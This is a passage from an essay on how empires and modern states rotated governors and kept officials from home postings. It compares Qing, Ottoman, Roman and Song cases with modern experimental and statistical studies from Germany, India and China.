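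Gu was equally confident that magistrates would not favour their relatives. He pointed out that the magistrates of Qufu, Confucius's home town, governed their home district and were seldom greedy or cruel. But Qufu was a single county with a unique status, so it is weak evidence for the other thirteen hundred or so, and the Qing never tried the plan elsewhere.

### Egypt's governors and the resident beys

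In Egypt the people who stayed had soldiers of their own. The Ottomans conquered the country in 1517 from the Mamluks, a ruling class of soldiers who had been bought as slaves, trained in their masters' households and then freed. *The Military Household in Ottoman Egypt* (Hathaway, 1995) reports that the new rulers admitted cooperative Mamluks into the administration. Its important posts included commander of the pilgrimage to Mecca, treasurer and the officer who delivered the annual tribute to Istanbul. In the eighteenth century the governor still came from Istanbul and usually soon left. The beys, the leading local officers, stayed in Cairo and went on buying and training mamluks for their own households.

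The beys used this permanence to increase their income. Engel (2017), in *Ottoman Egypt in the mid eighteenth century*, traces how they began to acquire tax farms in the seventeenth century and then took advantage of the governors' short tenures to seize their revenues. From the 1760s, the beys also tried to take more from the tribute, partly by charging expenses to it that Istanbul had not approved.

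How much short terms contributed to the beys' power depends on how old that power was. *Mamluk Survival in Ottoman Egypt* holds that Mamluk leaders recovered political power astonishingly quickly after the conquest. If so, the short-term governors inherited the problem. Hathaway (1996) disputes the traditional view that Egypt's military elite revived the institutions of the old sultanate. If she is right, the beys' households owed more to Ottoman conditions, and the quick turnover of governors is a more plausible cause of their power.

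Engel also rejects the common view that eighteenth-century governors were figureheads. When the commander of the pilgrimage, Osman Bey, fled Cairo in 1744, about 11.8 million paras (small silver coins) of the 1742 tribute were missing. Istanbul told the governor, Rağıb Mehmed Pasha, to check the account books and collect the money from the rivals who had taken Osman's property. It also warned Rağıb and an earlier governor that they would have to cover the loss themselves if their leniency had caused it. The beys asked to settle for 7.5 million. Rağıb mostly succeeded in recovering old debts, and he restarted grain shipments to Mecca and Medina after a break of almost nine years. A governor with firm backing could still make the beys pay, but each new governor had to start over with beys who had stayed in Cairo.

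Ali Bey, who became the leading bey in Cairo in 1760, went furthest in challenging Istanbul. He built a force of 10,000 soldiers and openly defied the sultan between 1768 and 1772. The reference work Country Studies describes him driving out the governor, issuing decrees in his own name and invading Syria, though it dates his break with Istanbul to 1760. His general Mehmed Bey turned against him in 1772 and later paid the missing tribute. Engel concludes that the beys never established an autonomous administration in the eighteenth century. But Mehmed's successors paid irregularly, and although Istanbul had recovered its money for a while, it had not regained control of the men who collected it.

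### The garrison of Algiers and the marriages of Constantine

The governors of Algiers lost their power more completely. From 1587 the sultans sent pashas there for three years at a time, while the janissaries stayed for their whole service. In 1659 the janissaries' council stripped the pasha of his power but left him his title. From 1671 a ruler called the dey governed, and in 1711 the dey refused to let a new pasha land and obtained the title of pasha for himself.

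The garrison's soldiers were outsiders, like the pashas. Colonialism Through the Veil's *Dependent Power* (2019), a study of Ottoman governors in Algeria, explains that the sultans had promised to keep sending recruits from Anatolia. Sons of Turkish soldiers and local women tried to seize power in 1629 and failed, and afterwards the Turks mostly kept these sons out of the highest offices. The soldiers took over because they stayed, were armed and could share in the profits of piracy, while a pasha served for three years and depended on them for protection.

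Constantine, the eastern province under Algiers, did not regularly rotate its governors for much of its history. Its first five governors, from 1567, stayed for 7, 14, 20, 14 and 25 years. Later ones served shorter terms, and by 1713, after six years of rapid turnover, tribes in the Aurès mountains were in revolt. The new governor, Kelian-Hussein, lost his first campaign against them. He did better after marrying into one of the leading Aurès families, although Ottoman rules discouraged such marriages. An older French historian credited his success to his travels through the province and higher tax revenue. Both explanations may be right, since a governor with local in-laws could travel and collect taxes more safely.

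Ahmed el-Colli, who governed from 1756 to 1771, began as a janissary officer and married into two powerful families, one of which controlled the dangerous road between Algiers and Constantine. People first called him Ahmed the Turk and later named him after Collo, the Algerian town where he had lived. But local ties alone were not enough. Hossein Bey, a governor's son with a local mother, got the post in 1806 because local notables paid the dey to appoint him. He had no experience in the janissaries, who blamed him for a military defeat and had him killed after a year.

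Colonialism Through the Veil concludes that the most successful governors were Turks with janissary service and local wives. But success may also explain the marriages, because a governor who survived for years had more time to marry well, and families preferred sons-in-law who already looked powerful. The case of Ahmed Bey, the last governor, is more convincing because he married into leading families seven times before his appointment. Even well-connected governors remained at the mercy of the dey in Algiers, who usually decided their fate. Between 1792 and 1826 eighteen governors lost the post, most often by assassination. Marriage made a governor more effective without making him independent, at least while Algiers could punish him. After the French captured Algiers in 1830, Ahmed held Constantine on his own until 1837.

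### Breaking away and ruling in practice

Rotation can stop an official from breaking away with his province's soldiers and taxes, but a local group can still decide what the government there does. This could be called local capture. Even a thoroughly captured province can pay its taxes, and a ruler may not much care who runs it as long as the taxes arrive.

In Qing China the rules seem to have worked well at preventing officials from breaking away, but badly at preventing local capture. Governors who moved under the ordinary rules did not set up rival states. The most serious attempt came from Wu Sangui, a general whom the court had left in control of Yunnan, in the far south-west, with his own army for more than a decade. He rebelled in 1673 after the Kangxi emperor agreed to his supposed wish to retire, and the war lasted eight years. Zeng Guofan's army was another exception, though he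 chose to disband most of it. At the local level, the clerks and diviners who stayed in the counties passed their positions to their sons.

The Ottoman record is more mixed. Governors with short terms sometimes rebelled, but they usually wanted better posts or a change of ministers, and rarely a separate state. Local groups gained power in many provinces, as the rise of the *ayan* (provincial notables) also showed, and in Egypt and Algiers this made it possible to break away. Ali Bey tried to do so in Egypt. The deys of Algiers largely succeeded, although they still received their title and recruits from the sultan.

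Towns in Rome's provinces already ran their own daily affairs with Rome's approval, so short terms for governors did not hand power to local notables. Under the Republic, the danger to Rome itself came from long commands.

The clerks threatened the Qing less than a governor's army would have, largely because their power ended at the county boundary. No commander could order the clerks of several counties to act together. They did not always agree even within one county. In Nanbu the yin-yang officer and the head of the Daoists repeatedly sued each other over control of the local spirit mediums. Clerks also depended on the state's authority for their income, because people paid for an entry in the tax register only while the government could enforce it. A clerk who had cheated the dynasty for years could still lose his income if it fell, whereas a general with a loyal army could keep his soldiers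 and collect the taxes himself.

Gu would have said that dispersed power weakened a dynasty in a different way, by leaving counties that nobody cared enough to defend. The events of 1644 give this view some support, since the rebel Li Zicheng marched from Xi'an to Beijing in about two months and many towns on his route surrendered. But the Ming was also short of money and fighting the Manchus, so the magistrates' short terms explain only part of the collapse.

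Local groups helped bring down the Qing once they had organisations that reached beyond a single county and soldiers on their side. From 1909 local notables sat in elected provincial assemblies, and the provinces had new armies. In the autumn of 1911 assembly leaders and army officers declared one province after another independent, and most of the governors, who were still outsiders, could not stop them.

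## What did short terms and outside appointments cost?

Short terms and outside appointments could keep governors loyal and still do great harm to the people they governed. An official who expected to leave soon had reason to take what he could. An official from another region also spent part of his term learning how the place worked. Extortion and lost competence should be considered separately, because an official may extort money from a province he knows well, and even an honest newcomer may be of little use in his first year.

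### Why a short stay rewards plunder

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) asks why most people under Feng Yuxiang, a warlord in 1920s China, apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed, even though the warlords who had conquered much of the country taxed it heavily for their own benefit. Olson argues that a roving bandit gains nothing by leaving his victims anything, since someone else will rob them next. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect every year, so he earns more by taking a regular share and leaving people enough to make sowing worthwhile. He will even pay for a dyke if the larger harvest raises his own take by more than the dyke costs.

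A settled ruler who expects to lose power soon has the same incentives as a roving bandit. Olson's rule is that such a ruler gains by seizing any asset that is worth more now than the tax it will yield in his remaining time. Suppose an ox is worth 100 coins and its work brings in 20 coins of tax a year. A ruler who will be gone in three years gets 60 coins by taxing the farmer and 100 by taking the ox. He is better off leaving the ox with the farmer only if he expects to stay more than five years.

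An official governing a whole province faces the same choice. Suppose he starts with a tax base of 100 and keeps what he collects. If he takes 20% a year, the base grows by 5% a year. If he takes 50%, it shrinks by 30% a year as people sell their animals or leave. These numbers are invented, but they show how the length of his term changes which rate he chooses.

| Years in office | Total from taking 20% | Base left behind | Total from taking 50% | Base left behind |
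|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 105 | 50 | 70 |
| 3 | 63 | 116 | 110 | 34 |
| 6 | 136 | 134 | 147 | 12 |
| 7 | 163 | 141 | 153 | 8 |
| 10 | 252 | 163 | 162 | 3 |

An official collects more by taking half than by taking a fifth if his term is six years or shorter, and less if it is seven or longer. If three officials in a row serve three years each and all take half, they collect 160 in total, of which the first gets 110. If all three took a fifth, they would collect about 221. But each one collects more for himself by taking half, whatever base he inherits.

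An uncertain term can do as much damage as a short fixed one. If an official runs the same risk of dismissal at the end of every year, plunder pays better in this example once that risk passes about 22%. Around 1570, 70% of Ottoman district governors lost their posts within three years, a risk of roughly a third each year.

Olson was writing about rulers, who answer to nobody. A governor has a superior who can punish or promote him, so he may behave well in a poor province in the hope of getting a better one. Long tenure is also only a partial remedy, because Olson's settled ruler still raises taxes until a further increase would bring in less revenue, as Olson thinks the Bourbon kings of France did. In the Marginal Revolution post *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that settled bandits are much better than roving ones. He objects that the argument treats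 them as profit-maximising businessmen, which Stalin and Mao were not.

### Verres in Sicily

Gaius Verres governed Sicily from 73 to 71 BC, and his trial for extortion left an unusually full record of what a Roman governor could take. Most of the island's farmers paid a tithe of their grain under a law that went back to Hiero, a king of Syracuse. Each year the governor auctioned the right to collect each district's tithe, and the bidder who promised Rome the most grain won. Cicero, who prosecuted, accused Verres of a secret partnership with the collectors.

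Cicero works through the accounts of the district of Leontini in his speech on grain, *In Verrem 2.3* (translated 1928). He reckons that the collectors took 540,000 *modii* of wheat (a *modius* was a little under nine litres) plus a 6% surcharge, sent 216,000 to Rome and kept about 356,000. They also charged the farmers cash fees.

Verres argued in his defence that Rome had gained because he sold the tithes for a high price. Cicero answered by describing a farm manager who sells off the timber, the roofing and the livestock and sends the owner more money than usual. The owner is delighted until he learns where the money came from. This is close to Olson's rule about seizing assets. It also suggests why the capital might be slow to notice that a governor was ruining a province, since for a year or two he could send home better returns than an honest one.

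Farmers had to register with their local magistrates every year, so Cicero could compare the start of Verres's term with his third year. The number of farmers fell from 84 to 32 in Leontini, from 187 to 86 in Mutyca, from 252 to 120 in Herbita and from 250 to 80 in Agyrium, a 59% drop overall. Cicero chose these districts, presumably because they made Verres look bad. He also exaggerates in the same speech, claiming that barely a tenth of the farmers stayed, though his own figures show that 41% did. Some of the missing farmers may have stayed on their land and kept off the register, since Verres's agents prosecuted people over what they declared.

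The best support for Cicero comes from Lucius Metellus, Verres's friend and successor, who discouraged witnesses from testifying. Yet Metellus wrote to the consuls about "the surviving farmers" and how few there were. He had gone back to the old tithe law, accepted lower prices and begged the farmers to sow as much as they could.

Metellus's example also weakens the case against short terms, because he governed Sicily only briefly. Verres's predecessor Sacerdos, whom Cicero calls upright, governed it for one year, and Verres for three. By Olson's reasoning, all three terms were short enough to make plunder profitable, but only Verres is known to have plundered on this scale. A short term may explain why a dishonest governor hurried, but not why Verres was dishonest.

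### Trials after the term

Rome relied on the courts to deter such men. Nobody could prosecute a governor while he held his command, so a short term at least exposed him to prosecution sooner. From 149 BC a standing court heard provincials' claims for the return of what governors had taken from them.

The prospect of a trial could make a governor steal more. In the opening speech of *In C. Verrem* (translated 1903), Cicero says that many people in Sicily had heard Verres explain how he had divided his three years as governor. Verres would keep the profits of one year for himself, give those of the second to his patrons and defenders, and save those of the third, the most lucrative, for the judges. Cicero adds that the provinces would soon ask Rome to abolish extortion trials, because without them a governor would steal only enough for himself and his children.

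A prosecutor reported these boasts to shame the jury, so he may have tidied the division into three himself. The incentive is still believable. An acquittal cost the same however long a man had governed, so a governor with one year had to raise in that year what Verres could raise over three.

Some juries were certainly bribed. In 81 BC Sulla had given the juries of the extortion court to senators, who had governed provinces or hoped to. Cicero lists senators convicted of taking bribes as jurors, and recalls a trial in which the jurors received voting tablets of different colours, evidently so that whoever had bribed them could check their votes. Quintus Calidius, a former praetor, said after his conviction that it was not decent to condemn a man of his rank for a bribe of less than 300,000 sesterces.

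Before Sulla, wealthy men outside the senate served as jurors, and Cicero claims that in nearly fifty years nobody suspected them of taking bribes. But their verdicts could still be unjust. In 92 BC such a jury convicted Publius Rutilius Rufus of extortion in the province of Asia, which he had helped to protect from Roman tax collectors who had friends in the jurors' class. He then went to live in the province, where the people he had supposedly robbed welcomed him.

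Verres's friends tried to delay his trial until the following year, when his lawyer, Hortensius, would be consul. Cicero called his witnesses at once instead of opening with a long speech, and Verres went into exile before the second hearing. Cicero never needed to deliver most of his speeches, but he published them the same year (Sabidius 2010). Famous Trials' *The Trial of Gaius Verres* presents 70 BC as the end of ten years of misrule by the senatorial oligarchy. A new law soon made senators share the juries with other wealthy men, but governors went on robbing provinces.

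### Judges and magistrates with money to recover

Ottoman peasants faced the same behaviour on a smaller scale. Barkey finds in court records that landholders knew they would soon move, so they exploited their temporary estates quickly and put back almost nothing. An Ottoman adviser she quotes wanted governors-general to have long appointments, because men without secure posts were "liable to resort to injustice".

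Judges had a further reason to extort money, since they had no court fees to live on between posts. A judge who served for eighteen months and then waited eighteen more had to earn three years' living in half that time. The seventeenth-century traveller Evliya Çelebi routinely noted that a judgeship was worth a certain amount a year "in justice" and twice as much "in injustice".

Longer terms would not have solved this problem. If there are two candidates for every court, judges as a group spend half their careers waiting for a post, whether each term lasts one year or six. Longer terms would only have made each wait longer. The government could have paid all judges between posts, as it did the most senior ones, or trained fewer of them.

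Qing magistrates often arrived in debt. They borrowed for the journey, for presents to superiors and for the private staff they brought along, and some lenders secured a place on that staff to make sure they were repaid. The avoidance rule added to the debt by sending men far from home. To recover a debt of 60, an official would need 20 a year over a three-year term, but 40 a year over eighteen months. Wilbur (1978) writes that Qing officials made as much money as possible against lean years because their posts were impermanent. He also blames the corruption of the examination system.

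### Tiberius and the flies

The emperor Tiberius, who ruled from AD 14 to 37, kept governors in place for so long that people asked him why. According to Josephus's *The Antiquities of the Jews*, he answered that all governors want to get as much as they can, and that those who may have to leave at any moment fleece people faster. He compared governors to flies on a wounded man. When a passer-by offered to drive the flies away, the man begged him not to, because these flies were full of blood and hurt him less than fresh, hungry ones would.

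The governor in Tiberius's fable takes less because he has had enough, whereas Olson's wants as much as ever but gains more by being patient. Few people who have watched rich men at work will believe the fable's explanation. Tiberius came closer to Olson's view in another remark, recorded by the biographer Suetonius, that a good shepherd shears his sheep and does not skin them.

Josephus did not believe the explanation himself, and the reasons that he, Tacitus and Cassius Dio give have nothing to do with the provincials. Josephus calls Tiberius a great delayer of business, and his proof is that Tiberius sent only two governors to Judea in twenty-two years, Gratus and Pontius Pilate. In the passage of the *Annals* on the Classical Wisdom website, Tacitus reports less flattering theories, including a dislike of fresh worry and reluctance to see many men promoted. Another is that Tiberius could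 not decide, because he feared that the best men would endanger him and that the worst would disgrace the state. Tiberius even appointed governors whom he never allowed to leave Rome. Cassius Dio adds that late in the reign so many senators had died that there were too few to send as replacements.

Pilate governed Judea for about ten years, and his record is a poor argument for long tenure. The chapter headings in *The Works of Flavius Josephus* include a disturbance among the Samaritans, in which he killed many of them, and the accusation that followed. The governor of Syria sent him back to Rome to answer for it. Josephus also writes that Pilate spent Temple money on an aqueduct for Jerusalem. A governor who expected to leave within a year would have been unlikely to build one, but the people whose sacred funds paid for it rioted.

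Another of Tiberius's long-serving men, Gaius Silius, commanded on the upper Rhine for seven years and later faced charges of treason and extortion. Tacitus thought the prosecution was political but did not doubt that the extortion was real.

Landlords who never moved could be just as harsh. Barkey notes that some European peasants rebelled against landlords who exploited them. The Ottoman life-term tax farms are not a good test of whether a long-term interest in a village makes a man careful with it, because many buyers leased out the collection to people who could still be looking for quick gains.

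### Time lost in learning the post

Even an honest outsider had to learn the district. Wilbur writes that the law made the Qing official a stranger who often did not understand local problems and at times did not know the local dialect. Officials shared a spoken language based on northern speech, but farmers in Guangdong or Fujian did not speak it, so the magistrate heard their testimony through an interpreter.

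In 1728 the Yongzheng emperor complained that he could not understand officials from Fujian and Guangdong when they presented themselves to him, and asked how people in other provinces would understand them once they took up posts there. He expected clerks to relay messages between the officials and the people and to distort them. He ordered the two provinces to teach standard pronunciation, but most of the schools set up for this soon lapsed. Roman governors also used interpreters. Cicero says that Verres, as governor of Sicily, employed his interpreter Valentius more to help him steal than to translate Greek.

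Subjects also had to learn about each new official. Barkey opens her article with a story by Ivo Andrić in which Bosnian peasants have just got used to one Ottoman governor's habits when the government replaces him with another who has different whims.

If an official serves for T years and needs L years to learn the post, the share of the term left for competent work is (T − L)/T. With a year of learning, a three-year term leaves 67%, an eighteen-month term leaves 33%, and a one-year term leaves nothing. If an Ottoman judge needed a year to learn his district, the cut in judges' terms from three years to eighteen months halved this share.

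The formula is too crude because it counts the official as useless until a certain day and fully competent afterwards. It also ignores what he can carry over from one post to the next. Suppose half of his first year taught him how to run any court and half taught him about this town. In his third post he needs only six months to learn the job, so he is competent for 67% of even an eighteen-month term. Rotation therefore wasted less when officials moved between similar places, as Ottoman district governors often did, or when veterans took the difficult posts, as in the Qing counties. The formula also leaves out the time before the official arrives, which could be long when an avoidance rule reduced the number of eligible candidates. Cai Yong complained about such delays on the northern frontier.

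A term of three to five years, which Dio's Maecenas recommended, recovers most of the competence lost to short terms but does little about greed. Under the same assumptions, extending a term from eighteen months to three years doubles its useful share, while extending it from three years to six adds only about 17 percentage points. In the earlier example, an official with three years would still collect 110 by plunder, compared with 63 by restraint.

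### The Song army

The Song dynasty (960 to 1279) accepted a less competent army to prevent coups. Its founder, Taizu, was a general whose own troops had proclaimed him emperor. He persuaded his leading generals to retire and kept the best soldiers in an imperial army, whose units moved between the capital and the provinces without their commanders, usually every three years. Song writers said that soldiers and their generals did not know each other. Taizu wanted this separation, though writers of the time added that travel kept the men fit and shared out hard postings fairly.

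It worked very well as a means of control. No Song frontier commander led a rebellion like An Lushan's against the Tang, and no general seized the throne between 960 and the fall of the northern capital in 1127.

The harm done by short terms and outside appointments became clear in the war against the Tangut state of Western Xia, in the north-west. Between 1040 and 1042 the Song lost three major battles. At the second, near the Haoshui River in 1041, the general Ren Fu rode into an ambush and died with thousands of his men. Song accounts attributed the defeat partly to his having taken command just before the fighting, with troops he had not trained. In 1044 the Song made peace by agreeing to send yearly gifts of silk, silver and tea.

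The Song had other weaknesses besides rotation. It was short of cavalry horses, while the Tanguts held good pasture, and ministers far from the front argued over strategy. But commanders at the front thought they could fix the problem of generals leading troops they did not know. In 1040 Fan Zhongyan, a civil official sent to defend Yanzhou, divided its 18,000 soldiers among six generals, who each trained 3,000 men and then led them. In the 1070s the reforming minister Wang Anshi extended this approach by placing units under permanent commanders in fixed regions, which largely ended the old rotation. The army that failed to save the capital from the Jurchen in 1127 had worked under the newer system for half a century, so its defeat is weak evidence against Taizu's rotation system.

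Taizu himself made exceptions for some commanders on the northern frontier. He left them in place for ten years or more and let them keep local trade revenue, but gave them only a few thousand men each. With so few soldiers, a general who knew his men well was less of a threat.

### What kept the costs down

Governments shortened the time officials needed to learn the job by writing things down. A new Qing magistrate could read the county's gazetteer on the journey and consult handbooks on what to do when he arrived. Huang Liuhong, a former magistrate, published one in the 1690s that covers topics from the first day's ceremonies to the examination of corpses. These books taught the general part of the job well, but they couldn't help him work out which of two neighbours was lying about a boundary.

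The law also gave an incoming magistrate about two months to check his predecessor's accounts. If he accepted them and money was missing, he became liable for it. The rule protected the state's treasury more than the villagers, because extorted bribes did not appear in the accounts.

Rome achieved some continuity because each governor issued an edict announcing the rules he would apply, and governors copied heavily from one another. When Cicero went to Cilicia in 51 BC, he took much of his edict from the one Quintus Mucius Scaevola, a governor with a reputation for honesty, had issued for Asia more than forty years earlier. In Sicily, Hiero's tithe law gave Metellus a working system to restore, and the annual registers showed how many farmers had gone.

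Ottoman surveyors recorded what each village owed, and judges left their court registers for their successors. A cavalryman new to his timar could look up his dues, and peasants could go to court if he demanded more, though the judge might also be short of money. In the Qing counties, clerks controlled the equivalent records.

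## What do modern studies of transfers and home postings find?

Governments still move officials on a schedule and keep them away from home. In 1998 the German government told its departments to rotate staff in posts where bribery was a risk, and U4, a research centre on corruption, describes customs services that move officers between offices at regular intervals. China and India both restrict home postings for senior officials. Economists and political scientists have used personnel records, surveys and laboratory games to measure the effects of such practices, which historians can only infer from careers and scandals.

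### Bribery between strangers

Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, used students in Bonn to test the idea behind the German directive. Half of them played firms and half played officials, and the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds a firm could offer its official up to nine talers, the game's currency, and making an offer cost two talers. An official who accepted received three times the amount offered, and both players then ran a 0.3% risk of losing everything they had earned. Next, the official chose between an honest decision, which paid both players 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took three talers from each of the 16 other people in the session.

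Suppose the firm offers six talers and the official accepts. If he makes the corrupt decision, both end up with 48. If he keeps the money and decides honestly, he has 54 and the firm has 28. A firm that will probably never meet him again therefore has good reason not to pay. If they meet every round, the firm can stop paying him once he cheats it, which gives him a reason to make the corrupt decision.

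Abbink compared 54 students who got a new partner at random each round with 18 pairs from an earlier experiment who stayed together. Changing partners cut the average bribe offer by 44%, from 2.93 talers to 1.65. The share of rounds that ended in a corrupt decision fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials who had been offered a bribe were also less likely to return the favour.

Real rotation is much weaker than rotation in Abbink's experiment. A customs officer who moves every three years deals with the same importers for those three years, and importers at his next post can ask his previous clients what he is like. Abbink's players were anonymous and changed partners every few minutes. His officials also had nothing to learn, so the experiment doesn't measure the loss from replacing people who know the work, as he acknowledges.

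In later experiments, rotation changed what officials did more reliably than what firms did. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, Bühren (2020) found that officials in both countries more often kept a bribe without returning the favour when they faced strangers. German players acting as firms offered fewer and smaller bribes, apparently because they expected this. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour for a bribe. Rotation did not reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

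### Indian officers in their home states

The Indian Administrative Service, India's elite civil service, had about 3,600 centrally recruited officers in 2014. They run districts early in their careers and government departments later. The central government assigns each recruit to a state for life. For those who joined between 1984 and 2005, it set aside a third of each state's vacancies for people from that state, and nearly all recruits asked for their home state. A reform in 2008 let recruits rank the other states too, and another in 2017 grouped the states into zones, to spread recruits more widely.

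Recruits assigned to their home state had ranked, on average, 11 places higher than the rest, so a simple comparison would be biased in their favor. Xu, Bertrand and Burgess (2020) avoided this problem in *Organization of the State* by using the fact that recruits competed for home places only against people from the same state and caste category who joined in the same year. Recruits who happened to have no such rival were about 23 percentage points more likely to be assigned to their home state, and otherwise looked much like those who had rivals.

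In 2012 and 2013, 831 senior civil servants, politicians, journalists, business leaders and heads of voluntary organisations rated 1,472 officers in India's 14 larger states, all with at least eight years' service. Xu and colleagues estimate that a home posting lowered an officer's rating for effectiveness by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, about half the gap between officers who had been suspended and those who had not. Raters also thought home officers more corrupt and less able to resist improper political pressure. A simple comparison of home officers with others had shown no difference, which suggests that the home officers' higher exam rank had hidden the effect.

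The average effect varies widely between states. Home officers did worst in Bihar, Rajasthan and Karnataka, and no worse than outsiders, or slightly better, in Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Kerala. The penalty was concentrated in states that scored badly on a corruption index, where it was larger when more officers from the same state had joined in the same year. Home officers in those states were also more likely to be suspended, mostly after 25 years or more in the service.

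The main weakness is that ratings are opinions. Xu and colleagues got similar results when they compared only officers rated by the same person, and when they allowed for whether the rater knew the officer personally. Suspensions are more objective, but they are rare and can be political. The comparison between more and less corrupt states also covers only 14 states, which differ in many other ways.

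### Why another study found gains from local officers

Bhavnani and Lee (2017), in *Local Embeddedness and Bureaucratic Performance*, seemed to reach the opposite result for the same service. They used the records of 4,793 officers and the 1991 and 2001 censuses to test whether villages gained more high schools in districts where more of the officers came from the state. Politicians influence later postings, but states tend to assign new recruits to districts by arbitrary methods such as alphabetical order. Bhavnani and Lee therefore used the share of local officers among those in their first five years to estimate the effect of local officers in general.

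When the share of local officers rose by 27 percentage points (one standard deviation), the share of villages with a high school rose by 0.6 points, from an average of about 13%. In a district of median size, this meant roughly eight more schools in ten years. Local officers had no effect on the number of villages with telephones, which district officers did not control, so general prosperity probably doesn't explain the result. There was no gain in districts where fewer than about 20% of people could read in 1971, or in states with low newspaper circulation.

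Bhavnani and Lee could compare only two censuses and had no records of officers who had retired before 2007 or of the state civil servants who held some district posts. They also warn that schools are easy to see, and that local officers might do less for things that are harder to observe, such as teaching quality.

The two teams disagree partly because they measured different things. If an officer built more schools but took bribes from the builders, the census would show a gain and his colleagues would rate him low on honesty. Bhavnani and Lee also studied officers while they worked in the districts, usually early in their careers, whereas many of the officers in the survey had moved on to run departments in the state capital. Seniority cannot fully explain the difference, because in the more corrupt states home officers already had lower ratings after nine to twelve years.

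Both teams found that the effect of home ties depended on local conditions. Bhavnani and Lee explain this by accountability. A local officer knows the area better and may care more about it, but local elites can also reach him more easily. Where people can read about officials' failings in the newspapers, they can press politicians, who can transfer the officer. Kerala, India's most literate state, and Bihar, one of the least literate, fit this account. Uttar Pradesh does not, because home officers there did no worse than outsiders even though literacy was low. Xu and colleagues found that corruption still mattered after they allowed for each state's level of human development, which includes schooling. Literacy and honest government may therefore matter separately, but neither team tested the other's explanation directly.

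The Carnegie Endowment (2016), a research institute, suggested that India's governments discuss letting states try a higher proportion of local officers and track their performance. Such a trial could measure schools, bribery and public opinion for the same set of officers, which would resolve more than another comparison of separate studies.

### Transfers as reward and punishment

Indian officers stay in their states for life but change posts often. Xu and colleagues report that the median posting lasted 14 months and that the median officer worked in 13 different departments. One officer who joined in 1992 ran five districts in Bihar, a state milk cooperative and a section of the finance department, and then became an economic official at India's embassy in Washington.

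Politicians cause much of this movement. In *Traveling Agents* (2012), Lakshmi Iyer and Anandi Mani found that officers moved more often when a state got a new chief minister, the head of its government. State politicians cannot easily dismiss officers or cut their pay, but they can send them to better or worse posts. According to Bhavnani and Lee, Iyer and Mani found that the average posting lasted 16 months and that only 56% of district officers kept a post for more than a year. They found no effect of transfers on public services such as schools, although officers and journalists had long complained that transfers did harm.

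That finding does not show that short postings are harmless. If nearly all postings are short, the comparison is between officers who stayed one year and officers who stayed two, and it gives little evidence of what an officer might achieve in five. By the learning-time measure used earlier, an officer who needs a year to learn a post has only a quarter of a 16-month posting left for competent work. It is also hard to tell from personnel records whether a particular transfer was a punishment, a favour or an ordinary vacancy.

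Other work casts doubt on the idea that these transfers restrain corruption. Helms, Pandya and Sekhri found that majority-foreign-owned firms reported more demands for bribes after India opened its economy to foreign investors, but found no evidence that politicians transferred officers to prevent this. Xu and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their study, *Social Proximity and Bureaucrat Performance* (2018), that new chief ministers preferentially promoted officers from their own home district, so a home officer might owe his career to the politician he was supposed to resist.

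India has since tried to slow transfers with a rule that, unlike imperial rotation, protects the officials. After a Supreme Court ruling in 2013, the central government changed the service's rules in 2014 to guarantee officers in its main posts at least two years, unless a board of senior officials recommended an earlier move.

### China's rules and the leaders who rose locally

The Chinese Communist Party's regulations for choosing officials, last revised in 2019, include avoidance rules. An official may not head the party committee, government, courts or police of the county where he grew up, and generally may not do so in his home prefecture. Local leaders must move after ten years in the same post, and nobody may serve more than two consecutive terms in the same post. The civil service law also bars officials from offices where a spouse or close relative would be their direct superior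 or subordinate. The ban on home postings is much narrower than the Qing ban, which covered an official's whole home province.

The centre appoints each province's top official, the party secretary, for five years but can replace them at any time. It often moves secretaries to the same post in another province. In 1991 Lu Feng, who ran the party's personnel department, said that one main reason for regular rotation was to break up local networks of connections, a plainer statement of purpose than most imperial governments left.

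Persson and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *The Limits of Career Concerns in Federalism*, asked whether provincial party secretaries with local ties governed differently. They collected the careers of 160 people who held 180 of these posts between 1980 and 2005, in every province except Tibet. They counted a secretary as local if he had risen from low to high office in the province he ran, wherever he was born. Local secretaries held about 35% of the posts.

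The centre might have sent outsiders to the provinces it trusted least, which would make a plain comparison misleading. Persson and Zhuravskaya therefore looked for something that affected the chance of a local appointment but did not depend on the province's condition. They used the past career of the party's national leader, who was more likely to have allies in provinces where he had once worked. Jiang Zemin, for example, had worked in Jilin, in the north-east. After he became leader and the sitting secretary's term had run out, Jilin became more likely to get a local secretary. Across the whole sample, such conditions raised the chance of a local appointment by 41 percentage points.

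| Difference under a local party secretary | Plain comparison | Using the national leader's career |
|---|---|---|
| Share of budget spent on education, health, culture and science | +1 percentage point | +3.5 percentage points |
| Primary school teachers | +1.7% | +9% |
| Construction output | −7.7% | −32% |
| Fees collected outside the official budget | −6.6% | −51.5% |

The two methods agree on the direction of each difference but not on its size. The larger estimates depend on only seven provinces, because in the rest the leader's career never changed the odds. When Persson and Zhuravskaya applied the plain comparison to only those seven, the gap in construction rose to 20% and the gap in fees to 18%, which explains part of the disagreement between the methods. It is safer to conclude that local secretaries spent more on schools and clinics and less on construction, by an uncertain amount.

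This hurt local secretaries' careers, since the centre tended to promote leaders whose provinces built infrastructure. It promoted locals less often than outsiders. Locals who were dismissed, however, were more likely to find a lower post in the same province, which gave them a fallback that did not come from the centre.

Persson and Zhuravskaya think local secretaries were mostly returning favors to the lower-ranking provincial officials and managers who had helped them rise. The spending gap was smaller in provinces with more unequal incomes, where the elite's wishes probably differed more from everyone else's. Secretaries who had only been born or educated in a province did not behave like those who had made their careers there. Persson and Zhuravskaya treat high informal fees as a sign that officials were preying on businesses, but the fall in fees could also mean that secretaries who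 had grown close to the owners were letting them off as a favor, as a Qing magistrate forgave his cousins' taxes.

If ties formed at work matter more than birthplace, a rule based on where an official grew up will miss many important ties. Rotation would address more of them, provided it moved officials before they reached top posts. Persson and Zhuravskaya report that China moved lower officials less often and rarely sent them to other provinces, so a future secretary could spend decades in one place.

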